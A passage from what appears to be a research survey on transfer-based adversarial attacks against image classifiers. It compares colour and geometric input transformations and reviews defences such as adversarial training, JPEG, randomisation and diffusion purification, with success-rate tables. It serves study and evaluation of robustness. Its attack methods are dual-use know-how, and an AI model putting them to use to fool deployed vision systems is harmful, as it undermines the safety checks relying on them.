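Here γ (gamma) is the step size. The system takes one such step and converts the new $h$ into four operations, which the attack applies in series. It does this from five random starting points, so each MI-FGSM iteration averages the gradients of five copies. The system selects the operations once, before the first iteration, which adds little computation.

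The supplement to *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* classes nine of the 20 operations as colour-based:

| Operation | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Divides pixel values by $2^m$, as in SIM | $m$ from 0 to 4 |
| Brightness | Multiplies pixel values | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Contrast | Moves pixels towards or away from grey | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Color | Mixes the image with its greyscale version | 0.5 to 1.5 |
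| Saturation | Multiplies S in HSV | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Hue | Shifts H in HSV | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Gamma | Lightens or darkens the middle tones | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Invert | Replaces each value $v$ with $255 - v$ | fixed |
| Sharpness | Blurs or sharpens | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Eight others are geometric: cropping, resizing, rotation by up to 30°, shearing and shifting along each axis, and a general affine change. The remaining three are Admix, Admix with darkening, and CutOut.

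The strongest fixed attack in the comparison, ADSCM, combines Admix, resizing, darkening and cropping. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, its average success rate was 45.1% against eleven defences, which included adversarially trained models, denoising and JPEG compression. AITL reached 61.0% in the same test. With four surrogates together, ADSCM reached 78.7% and AITL 84.6%.

AITL has an advantage in this comparison because its training uses results from ten extra models, one of them adversarially trained. Yuan and colleagues kept the training images and models separate from those in the final tests, so the system did not learn the test targets directly. But an ordinary attacker with only one surrogate model could not train it.

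The ranking of colour and geometric operations is based on how often AITL selected each one for 1,000 images. It selected Scale, a colour change, most often, and generally selected geometric operations more often than the other colour changes. These counts are only indirect evidence of usefulness because they do not measure how much less successful the attack would be without a given operation.

Yuan and colleagues also tested a control that picks operations at random from a list of 12, in which Scale is the only colour operation. It reached 44.8% against the eleven defences, about the same as ADSCM. AITL's lead over this control could come from better choices or from its longer list, so this comparison does not isolate the value of the colour operations either.

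### Whether the two findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "scale", which here means SIM's darkening, not resizing, so the operation AITL selected most often is a colour transformation.

Brightness is nearly the same operation as Scale, because both multiply every pixel value, but its factor never falls below 0.5, while Scale's goes down to 1/16. AITL's preference for Scale suggests that the strength of a colour change can matter more than its type. This agrees with the random-brightness experiments, where darker images transferred better to adversarially trained models.

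The two studies also tested different colour changes. Full greyscale was the best addition to DST, but AITL could not select it because the setting for its Color operation goes no lower than 0.5, which leaves the image with half its colour. Greyscale requires a setting of 0.

Colour changes also play different roles in the two methods. In Yun and colleagues' attacks, a greyscale copy adds a gradient without replacing anything. In AITL, each sequence has only four places, so a colour change takes one that a rotation or crop could have filled. An operation can therefore be useful as an addition without being among the best four.

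The success rates are hard to compare because they depend on how many copies each attack uses. Yuan and colleagues gave every attack five copies per iteration, whereas Yun and colleagues' attacks use between 1 and 165. Raising AITL's number from 5 to 15 increased its average success against the eleven defences from 61.0% to 71.3%.

*AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (Lu, Liu and He, 2023) compares geometric and colour changes more directly. A targeted attack must make the target model return one particular wrong label, which is much harder than causing just any mistake. Lu and colleagues started with DIM, TIM and MI-FGSM, then searched separately for the best set of geometric operations and the best set of colour operations to add. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent for images made on ResNet-50.

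| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.6 | 62.2 | 9.7 |
| With geometric operations | 91.5 | 86.6 | 59.5 |
| With colour operations | 67.2 | 56.0 | 15.0 |

Geometric operations raised attack success on all three targets, by 19 to 50 points. Colour operations raised it by 5 points on Inception-v3 and reduced it on the other two. Lu and colleagues concluded that colour operations were unhelpful and removed them from their attack.

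Darkening did better in their later tests. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, adding SIM's five darkened copies raised average success on nine unseen convolutional networks from 19.0% to 26.8%. The geometric attack also averages five copies but reached 60.4%, which is good evidence that geometric operations help more than darkening in targeted attacks.

The same ranking may not hold for untargeted attacks. Lu and colleagues used 300 iterations and a different loss, and their search favoured operations that raised the surrogate's score for the target label. A colour change that makes the true label less likely doesn't necessarily make a particular wrong label more likely.

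The two larger studies are therefore compatible. Geometric operations seem to bring the bigger gains, but greyscale and strong darkening can improve an attack that already uses geometric operations. In Yun and colleagues' tests, greyscale added 4.1 points on normally trained targets and 5.7 on adversarially trained ones.

### Changing the choice during the attack

*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Learning to Transform (L2T), which keeps adjusting its operations as the image changes, whereas AITL fixes them before the first iteration. At each iteration, L2T draws ten pairs of operations according to a set of probabilities, averages their gradients and updates the image. It then raises the probabilities of operations that gave the surrogate a high loss. L2T requires no separate training, and its success rate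 was at least 31 points higher than that of random selection with every surrogate tested.

L2T has no hue, saturation or greyscale operations. Its ten categories are rotation, scaling, resizing, block shuffling, mixing with other pictures, dropout, masking, frequency changes, cropping and shifting. Scaling appears to mean the darkening used in SIM, because resizing is a separate category and Zhu and colleagues describe Admix as a combination of mixing and scaling.

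They also removed one category at a time. The full attack averaged 89.7%. Removing scaling, which darkens the image, lowered the average to 76.2%, a loss of 13.5 points, although the text gives the loss as 23.5%. Removing block shuffling lowered it by 14.2 points and removing frequency changes by 14.1, so scaling was among the three most important categories.

These ten losses add up to 94.2 points, more than the full attack's success rate, because the operations depend on one another. The losses therefore cannot be read as shares of L2T's success. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often L2T selected each category.

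*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents OPS, an attack that combines transformations with random perturbations in a single optimisation problem. The abstract reports that OPS transfers better than earlier attacks with less computation, on both images and 3D point clouds, but gives no separate figure for colour.

*GADT* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the surrogate's gradient to tune saturation and motion blur before the main attack begins. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, this raised MI-FGSM's average success rate on seven unseen models from 54.0% to 72.1%. The same two changes without tuning raised it to 66.7%, so tuning accounted for less than a third of the gain.

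Ma and colleagues did not test saturation separately from blur. GADT also adds the perturbation to the recoloured and blurred image, so the final image can differ from the original by more than the usual budget, which gives GADT an advantage over plain MI-FGSM.

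## Transfer to adversarially trained models

In papers on transfer attacks, "adversarially trained" usually refers to three Inception networks from 2017: Inc-v3-ens3, Inc-v3-ens4 and IncRes-v2-ens. They are the adversarially trained targets in most of the results above. They were trained on fairly weak attacks, some generated on other networks. A second method trains a network against the strongest attack the trainer can find on that same network, and transfer attacks are much less effective against the result.

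### Training on images made against other networks

The simplest kind of adversarial training perturbs each training image with one gradient step on the network being trained. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this can lower the training loss without making the network robust. Training can bend the loss surface close to each image so that the network's own gradient points in a nearly harmless direction.

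In their tests on an Inception-v3 trained this way, a single-step attack computed on the network itself gave an error rate of 26.6%, while the same attack transferred from Inception-v4 gave 36.3%. Taking a small random step before computing the network's own gradient raised the error to 64.8%.

Ensemble adversarial training generates some of the adversarial images from other networks. The weights of these networks are fixed, so the training cannot distort their gradients. Half the images in each batch are adversarial, and their source alternates between the network being trained and the fixed ones. The fixed networks were Inception-v3 and a 50-layer ResNet for Inc-v3-ens3, the same two plus Inception-ResNet-v2 for Inc-v3-ens4, and Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 for IncRes-v2-ens. Every adversarial image still comes from a single gradient step.

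The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column gives the highest error rate among 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

| Network | Ordinary images | Single-step attack on itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, normally trained | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception-v3, trained on its own single-step images | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inc-v3-ens3 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
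| Inc-v3-ens4 | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| IncRes-v2-ens | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The most damaging transferred attack raised the error of Inc-v3-ens3 by about 10 percentage points, compared with 29 for the normally trained network. IncRes-v2-ens ranked top among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition between defences.

However, those 20 attacks were FGSM, other single-step attacks, I-FGSM and PGD, and none used momentum or transformed copies of the image. FGSM was the strongest because the iterative attacks transferred poorly. Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is similarly limited to future attacks that are not "much stronger" on average than those used in training. MI-FGSM and its successors are iterative attacks that do transfer, so the guarantee may well not cover them.

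### Training against the network's own worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal of adversarial training as a problem with two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the perturbation δ that most increases the loss at the network's current weights θ. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that perturbation. Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD.

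To check the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several test images. The runs ended at different perturbations but at very similar losses. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks will not find perturbations with much higher loss.

The difference between the two methods matters for transfer. Let $\delta_s$ be a perturbation made on a surrogate within the budget, and let $J_t$ be the target's loss. Then

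$$J_t(x+\delta_s,\, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J_t(x+\delta,\, y)$$

because $\delta_s$ is one of the perturbations over which the maximum runs. Mądry and colleagues' training pushes down the right-hand side. If it becomes low enough, no transferred image within the budget can fool the target, however many copies the attacker averaged.

Ensemble adversarial training lowers the loss only at single-step perturbations computed on a few networks, so the maximum loss within the perturbation budget can stay high. Tramèr and colleagues report that their networks are not robust to multi-step attacks computed directly on them. Many harmful perturbations therefore remain within the budget, and a transfer attack succeeds if it finds one of them.

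Although the inequality is exact, the protection is imperfect because PGD may miss the true maximum and a low loss on the training images does not guarantee a low loss on new ones. The protection also applies only up to the budget used in training. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' best network was 46% accurate under the strongest direct attack and 64% accurate under transferred attacks, so the transferred attacks were weaker, as expected, but still did substantial harm.

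### Why ordinary transferred images fail

In the paper that introduced TIM, Dong and colleagues argue that defended models resist transfer attacks because they use different parts of the image from normally trained models. They drew attention maps, which mark the regions that contribute most to a prediction. Three normally trained networks had similar maps, and the maps of four defended models differed from these. A perturbation that disrupts the regions the surrogate uses may therefore leave the regions the target uses intact.

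The maps illustrate this idea but do not test it. A better test would restrict a perturbation to the target's regions and measure whether it transferred better. Also, only one of the four defences was adversarial training, while the others alter or denoise the image before classifying it.

A second explanation is that adversarially trained models have learnt to ignore much of the fine noise that an attack on a normal surrogate adds to the image. Another normal network may respond to some of this noise. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the gradients of normal networks, which such an attack uses, look like noise, while those of defended models follow features a person can recognise.

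TIM fits this account because it smooths away the gradient's finest detail. *Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding TIM to MI-FGSM on Inception-v3 raised the success rate by 5.2 points on Inception-v4 and 11.7 points on Inc-v3-ens3. But smoothing also spreads the perturbation into neighbouring regions, so the result could equally support the attention-based explanation.

The region argument applies less directly to colour copies, because a colour transformation leaves every pixel in place. The argument could still matter if the surrogate uses different parts of a picture when the picture is darker or greyer. The target never receives the colour copies, so the earlier finding that adversarial training can increase a network's dependence on colour does not mean that these copies should fool an adversarially trained target.

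### What the extra copies change

Averaging gradients over the copies could help by reducing noise specific to the surrogate. Suppose that, for one colour value, the part of the gradient shared with other networks is 1, and the surrogate adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2. A single gradient then has the right sign 69% of the time. This rises to 87% for the mean of five independent gradients and 97% for the mean of fifteen. The real improvement is smaller because the copies share some errors.

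Removing the surrogate's noise should help the attack most against a target that is unaffected by that noise, because only the part shared by the two models affects such a target. Against a normally trained target, the attack becomes slightly weaker if the target had been responding to some of the noise.

The *Admix* paper provides a way to check. The table gives the paper's success rates (in per cent) for images made on Inception-v3 and the ratio of the second rate to the first.

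| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inc-v3-ens3 | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 43.6 | 13.1 | 30.5 | 0.30 |
| DIM | 64.3 | 19.9 | 44.4 | 0.31 |
| SIM | 69.4 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 0.47 |
| Admix | 82.6 | 39.0 | 43.6 | 0.47 |
| TIM | 48.8 | 24.8 | 24.0 | 0.51 |
| SIM with TIM | 71.8 | 48.2 | 23.6 | 0.67 |
| SIM with TIM and DIM | 83.6 | 65.2 | 18.4 | 0.78 |
| Admix with TIM and DIM | 89.0 | 72.2 | 16.8 | 0.81 |

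(The paper's text puts SIM at 30.7% on Inc-v3-ens3. Its table gives that figure for Inc-v3-ens4, so the text probably took it from the wrong column.)

The copies used in SIM and Admix widen the gap in percentage points, but SIM narrows it considerably as a ratio, because its success rate on Inc-v3-ens3 is two and a half times that of MI-FGSM. Only the attacks that include TIM have a smaller gap in percentage points than MI-FGSM.

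SIM's better ratio does not seem to come mainly from using more copies. Admix averages three times as many gradients as SIM and succeeds more often on both targets, yet the ratio stays at 0.47. DIM and SIM bring fairly similar gains on Inception-v4 (20.7 and 25.8 points), but on Inc-v3-ens3 SIM gains 19.4 points and DIM only 6.8.

Darkening itself is a likely reason, as the random-brightness experiments also suggested. There is also some evidence that the number of copies contributes. When Wang and colleagues blended in more than the usual three pictures, Admix tended to do worse on normal targets but kept improving on adversarially trained ones. No one has yet explained why darkening helps so much against these targets.

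The choice of surrogate complicates these comparisons. All three ensemble-trained targets were trained on adversarial images made on Inception-v3, the usual surrogate. SIM images made on ResNet-101 fooled Inception-v4 about as often as those made on Inception-v3 (68.9% and 69.4%), but they fooled Inc-v3-ens3 much more often (43.7% and 32.5%). Inc-v3-ens3's training on Inception-v3 images would explain this difference. Such training can't be the only factor, though, because Inc-v3-ens4 and IncRes-v2-ens were also trained on images made on Inception-ResNet-v2, which was still the best of the four surrogates against both.

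Adversarially trained surrogates provide another test of the noise explanation, because averaging should help little if their gradients contain little noise. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) used a normally trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one to attack four normally trained ImageNet models. Applying DIM's random resizing and padding at every iteration raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with the normal surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with the adversarially trained one.

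Jiang and Chen measured the gradients and found that resizing shifted them by a similar amount on both kinds of surrogate, but reduced their variance only where they were noisy. They present this only as a possible explanation, and the reversal did not appear on CIFAR-100. They did not test colour changes, which may shift the gradient less, so an attacker with an adversarially trained surrogate cannot assume that colour copies would help or harm.

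### Results on newer robust models

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes a newer adversarially trained target model, from Wong, Rice and Kolter's 2020 work on fast adversarial training. The next table compares attack success rates on this model and on a normally trained Inception-v3, using adversarial images made on ResNet-50 with the usual perturbation budget of 16.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained model |
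|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.7 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 37.4 | 40.6 |
| SIM | 52.1 | 40.8 |
| Admix | 67.7 | 41.8 |
| AITL | 82.8 | 45.8 |
| L2T | 90.7 | 48.6 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 60.9 |

The model would probably misclassify most of the images in I-FGSM's 39.7% without any attack, so the figure does not show that I-FGSM transfers well. Transfer is better measured by the rise above that baseline error rate. SIM's darkened copies add 14.7 points to MI-FGSM on Inception-v3 but 0.2 points on the adversarially trained model. On the latter, AITL, whose operations include colour changes, adds 5.2 points and OPS adds 20.3. Attacks can therefore transfer to this model, but OPS's gain is little evidence about colour because OPS mixes many operations with random perturbations.

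*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used stronger targets and a smaller budget. It took defences from RobustBench, a public ranking of models by how well they withstand strong attacks computed directly on them, and used its ImageNet budget of 4. LGV, an attack that uses many variants of the surrogate's weights, succeeded 87.4% of the time without the defence and 2.2% of the time against a 2020 adversarial training method. *RobustBlack* counts only images whose label the attack changes, so errors on ordinary images do not inflate the 2.2% figure as they do in the benchmark.

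The defences in the study include both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Within one family of defences, the model's architecture and size made little difference. Models that did well against direct attacks also tended to resist transferred ones, as expected from the inequality above.

Robust surrogates help somewhat. Djilani and colleagues report that using them raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and targets. BASES is not a pure transfer attack, because it queries the target to adjust the weights of several surrogates. Even with these queries, its success rate against the most robust models rose only from 1.26% to 12.55% when it used robust surrogates.

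Among the attacks Djilani and colleagues describe, Admix is the most similar to the colour attacks because it includes SIM's darkening. Neither their study nor the 2026 benchmark tests an attack built on hue, saturation, greyscale or separate colour channels. The success rates described earlier for such attacks come mainly from the three ensemble-trained networks of 2017, so they support claims only about those older targets. SIM's gain of 0.2 points on the 2020 model is a reason to doubt that these rates would hold for RobustBench's leading entries.

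## Transfer to defences that transform the input

An input-transformation defence applies a transformation $D$ to the input before passing it to the classifier $f_t$, so the target outputs $f_t(D(x+\delta))$. A transferred perturbation must still fool $f_t$ after $D$ is applied.

### What each defence removes

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resize and pad each image at random. They enlarge a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then pad it with zeros to 331 × 331, which allows 12,528 different results. Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels, which blurs the finest parts of a perturbation, and padding shifts what remains of it relative to the network's filters. The DIM attack, by many of the same researchers, computes its gradients on images resized and padded in almost the same way.

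Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Three bits give eight levels, about 36 apart on the 0 to 255 scale. Suppose an attack adds 16 to each value of the orange-brown pixel (200, 100, 50). Rounding erases the change in green, because 100 and 116 both become 109, but enlarges the change to 36 in red and blue. If colour values were spread evenly between the levels, rounding would enlarge the change to 36 in 44% of them and erase it in the rest, so the perturbation would become noisier but its average size would still be 16.

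JPEG compression converts the image to luminance and chroma, splits it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is usually larger for finer patterns. Most fine patterns in photographs are weak enough to round to zero with or without a small perturbation, so that part of the perturbation disappears. JPEG usually keeps less detail in chroma than in luminance. Greyscale copies encourage perturbations concentrated in luminance, which should therefore lose less, but this is a prediction from how JPEG works and not a measured result.

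Feature distillation is a variant of JPEG designed to protect classifiers. It replaces JPEG's usual rounding steps, which are chosen to suit the human eye, with steps meant to remove more of the perturbation and keep the frequencies needed for classification.

Learned denoisers are networks trained to remove the perturbation. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes two common ones. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) trains on a loss that compares the target classifier's features or scores instead of pixels. The neural representation purifier (NRP) learns, without labels, to give perturbed images nearly the same deep features as clean ones. In *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (2025), NRP worked on ImageNet but not on the small images of CIFAR-10, possibly because it had trained on larger photographs.

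Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into natural-looking images step by step. DiffPure is the best-known example. Before the denoising starts, the image has become

$$x_{noisy} = \sqrt{a}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-a}\;\eta$$

where η (eta) is standard Gaussian noise and $a$ sets how much of the image remains. *NatADiff* (2025) gives the intuition that this noise overwhelms the adversarial signal. For example, with $a = 0.8$ and pixel values from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation equivalent to 57 on the 0 to 255 scale, while a perturbation of 16 shrinks to 14. A change to a single pixel is lost in that noise. A change with the same sign across a 16 by 16 patch is not, because averaging over 256 pixels reduces the noise to 3.6. Diffusion purification should therefore remove fine perturbations better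 than coarse ones.

DiffPure takes roughly 160 to 210 times as much computation as NRP, according to the trigger-activation paper. *Keep It Real* (2025) found that a diffusion purifier can turn one image into visibly different outputs on different runs, and that purification sometimes causes the classifier to mislabel an image it would otherwise have classified correctly. A raw attack success rate counts these errors as successful attacks.

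### Surviving a set of transformations

Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), builds the transformation into the attack. It looks for a perturbation with a high average loss over a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[J(t(x+\delta),\, y)\big]$$

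The objective for colour copies has the same form, with $\mathcal{T}$ limited to colour changes. A high average usually means a high loss under most members of $\mathcal{T}$, so the perturbation tends to survive them. The objective doesn't constrain the loss under transformations outside $\mathcal{T}$, so only a test can show whether the perturbation survives those.

Xie and colleagues tested how well adversarial perturbations survive random resizing and padding. They attacked Inception-v3 without the defence, through one fixed padding pattern, and through 21 fixed patterns of resizing and padding at once. They then applied new random patterns to the attacked images before classifying them. They used FGSM and two iterative attacks, DeepFool and C&W. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and C&W balances the size of the perturbation against its effect on the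 class scores. The table gives Inception-v3's accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The tests with 21 patterns used 500 images, and the others used 5,000.

| Attack | Ignoring the defence, fresh patterns | Through one pattern, fresh patterns | Through 21 patterns, fresh patterns | Through 21 patterns, same 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 2 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 41.2 | 37.3 |
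| DeepFool | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 0.6 |
| C&W | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 | 0.6 |

Attacking through one pattern hardly helped, but attacking through 21 helped a great deal. C&W then fooled the network on nearly all of the 21 patterns, though on only 37% of images transformed with new patterns from the same narrow family. In a stricter test, Xie and colleagues attacked through three of the four ways to pad an image by one pixel and tested on the fourth. Accuracy rose from 0.8% to 70.2% under C&W but only from 36.4% to 39.6% under FGSM, so a cruder perturbation can carry over better to a transformation that was not used to create it.

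These tests used one network for both attack and defence, so they measure whether an attack survives the transformation, but not whether it transfers between models. When the models differ, transfer can be harder than surviving the transformation. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), DIM images made on Inception-v3 succeeded only 8.0% of the time against random resizing and padding, even though DIM itself resizes and pads, and 9.4% of the time against the adversarially trained IncRes-v2-ens with no such defence. Xie and colleagues put their random layers in front of IncRes-v2-ens in their 2017 competition entry. If the 2025 test did the same, the model behind the defence explains most of DIM's failure.

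### Random colour change as a defence

Xie and colleagues also tried random colour changes. They shifted brightness by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, multiplied saturation or contrast by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, or rotated the hue by up to 72°. The next table gives Inception-v3's accuracy in per cent when the attacker ignored the defence.

| Defence | Clean images | FGSM, budget 2 | FGSM, budget 10 | DeepFool | C&W |
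|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random brightness | 99.6 | 34.9 | 33.2 | 79.4 | 34.5 |
| Random saturation | 99.6 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 82.6 | 39.2 |
| Random contrast | 99.5 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| Random hue | 99.4 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 95.0 | 72.1 |
| Resizing and padding | 97.3 | 65.1 | 52.4 | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| Resizing, padding and saturation | 98.6 | 66.5 | 52.2 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
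| Resizing, padding and hue | 98.6 | 69.0 | 54.2 | 97.9 | 97.3 |

Colour changes do very little against FGSM. Random saturation raises accuracy by one point at the smaller budget, while resizing and padding raise it by 32. Adding a colour change to resizing and padding raises accuracy by at most another 4 points.

The matrix from the attack objective suggests why. If a colour transformation turns a pixel $p$ into $Mp$, it turns the adversarial pixel into

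$$M(p+\delta) = Mp + M\delta$$

The perturbation changes colour along with the image but stays on the same pixels. A brightness shift adds the same number to every pixel value, so it does not alter the perturbation δ unless values are clipped. A contrast change scales δ along with the image. Changing the hue moves parts of δ from one channel to another, which may be why it was the best colour defence.

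Training probably matters too. The four networks Xie and colleagues tested had trained on images with these same colour changes, over the same ranges. This helps to explain why they lost so little accuracy on clean images, but it may also weaken the defence. A network that has learnt to classify a photograph the same way after recolouring may well do the same with an adversarial image.

Colour changes appear to defend much better against DeepFool and C&W than against FGSM. DeepFool's images are only just across the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can push them back. FGSM is a better guide to how a transfer attack with a budget of 16 would fare, because such an attack does not aim for the smallest possible perturbation. Xie and colleagues tested neither MI-FGSM nor an attack on colour copies. An attack that included the defence's own colour changes among its copies should, by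 the EOT argument, survive them even better than FGSM did.

### Classifying in several colour spaces

*Using an ensemble color space model to tackle adversarial examples* (Gowda and Yuan, 2020) converts the image to other colour spaces instead of changing its colours at random. The defence first denoises the image, then gives it to four small networks, one each for RGB, LAB, HSV and YUV (a luminance and chroma space). It also crops the region where each network's final feature map is densest, enlarges it, and feeds it back to that network.

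The colour-space model's accuracy on ImageNet images stayed between 71.6% and 79.6% under five attacks in which the attacker knew the model, compared with 4.1% to 25.8% for ResNet-50. After both models had trained on adversarial images, the colour-space model did slightly worse than ResNet-50 against four of the five attacks.

The colour spaces are unlikely to explain the first result. Converting an image to YUV removes nothing from a perturbation, because the conversion is linear and reversible. A network on RGB images could reproduce the conversion exactly by adjusting its first layer's weights. Any benefit from the colour spaces would have to come from combining four differently trained networks, and Gowda and Yuan did not test the model without the extra spaces, the denoising or the second look. They also do not state whether the attacker's gradients passed through the denoiser. If the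 gradients did not, the attacks were weaker than the name "white-box" implies. Oddly, when the attacker knew the network but not the defence, accuracy under FGSM was 81.3%, higher than the 79.6% with no attack.

### Perturbations that change with the transformation

Random colour changes fail to stop FGSM, but adversarial images do not survive recolouring by nature. Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, built perturbations whose effect depends on the transformation. They give each setting $\theta_i$ of a transformation $T$ its own target label $y_i^*$ and solve

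$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i J\big(f(T(x+\delta;\,\theta_i)),\, y_i^*\big)$$

EOT would use the same label for every setting. Here a single perturbation has to produce several different mistakes.

One of their transformations is gamma correction, which raises each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power γ. A value of 0.25 becomes 0.5 when γ is 0.5 and about 0.06 when γ is 2. With a budget of 8, a single perturbation per image made ResNet-50 return one chosen label for γ near 0.5 in 100% of cases, another for γ near 1 in 96.2%, and a third for γ near 2 in 91.0%. The attacker can also choose the true label for γ near 1, so that the model classifies the image correctly until someone lightens or darkens it.

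ResNet-50 was largely invariant to the same changes on unperturbed images, classifying 92.3% of them correctly at γ = 0.5 and 90.7% at γ = 2. Whether an adversarial image still fools a classifier after a colour change therefore depends on what the attacker optimised, and the classifier's colour invariance on unperturbed images is not enough to predict it.

Tan and colleagues made and tested the gamma-dependent perturbations on the same network. Their experiments on unseen models cover only resizing and blurring, so it is unclear whether the separate gamma labels would transfer.

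On a defended ResNet-50, an untargeted version of the gamma attack succeeded 52.3% of the time against JPEG and 48.7% against HGD, averaged over the gamma settings. BPA, a recent transfer attack, succeeded 22.5% and 24.0% of the time. The comparison favours the gamma attack because gamma correction can change pixels by far more than the perturbation budget and causes some errors by itself.

### Results against purification

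In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested 19 input-transformation attacks against purifiers. None is a dedicated colour attack, though some include darkened copies. The table gives success rates in per cent for images made on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16.

| Attack | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| SIM | 35.6 | 60.3 | 17.7 |
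| DIM | 42.0 | 58.3 | 19.9 |
| TIM | 25.4 | 56.6 | 32.3 |
| Admix | 50.7 | 65.1 | 20.7 |
| AITL | 77.2 | 67.6 | 40.4 |
| L2T | 85.5 | 80.2 | 42.1 |
| OPS | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

Adding SIM's darkened copies to MI-FGSM doubles its success rate against HGD but raises it by only 1.8 points against NRP and 4.4 against DiffPure. TIM adds 19 points against DiffPure, although it does worse than MI-FGSM on most of the undefended models. This fits the noise calculation above, since TIM smooths the gradient and so produces a coarser perturbation. I-FGSM's 42.3% success rate against NRP is high for an attack that transfers so poorly, so many of those errors may come from the purifier itself.

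The figures for DiffPure vary widely between papers. Liu and colleagues report 31.6% for OPS, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 21 copies per iteration, whereas another paper reports 88.9%. The six attacks that Liu and colleagues compared ranged from 28.6% to 47.6%. The two papers use different surrogates and may also differ in the number of copies and the purifier's settings.

In their tests of NRP, attack success also depended heavily on the classifier behind the purifier. The same six attacks succeeded 75% to 82% of the time when NRP protected a ResNet-18, but only 30% to 41% of the time when it protected a vision transformer.

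*NatADiff* reports that Natural Color Fool, which recolours the whole image with no pixel budget, transferred much better with DiffPure than without it, whereas DiffPure stopped PGD. Broad colour shifts are the coarsest kind of change, so the noise DiffPure adds does little to hide them. Attacks on colour copies keep to a small pixel budget, so they may not share this advantage.

An attacker can also include a purifier in the attack. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes attacks that break DiffPure by computing gradients through its whole denoising process. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tests whether such an attack needs the target's own purifier. It applies PGD with EOT through one diffusion purifier, with a budget of 4. The resulting images fooled classifiers behind other diffusion purifiers, blurring filters and JPEG compression,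 although the purifiers stopped ordinary PGD. They also outperformed several attacks designed against diffusion purification. Here the images survived transformations outside the attack's objective, but that objective included a purifier, and the experiment does not test whether colour copies would have the same effect.

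## How much of the reported gain survives a fair comparison

Colour attacks usually differ from their baselines in other ways besides colour. For example, CSAM computes 66 gradients per iteration and SIM computes five, so CSAM's 25.5-point lead over SIM comes with about 13 times as much computation. Most of the papers described so far do not separate the effect of colour from the effect of extra computation.

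### Counting gradients

The simplest measure of an attack's compute is the number of gradient evaluations, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate. Ten steps of plain MI-FGSM need 10 evaluations per image, or 50 with five colour copies per step.

An equal-compute control would give the baseline 50 evaluations too. Running MI-FGSM for 50 steps would be a poor way to do this, because Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* that attacks with momentum converge within about ten iterations, and that further iterations can make transfer worse. Averaging the gradients of five identical copies of the image at each step would not help either, because the average equals the gradient of one copy.

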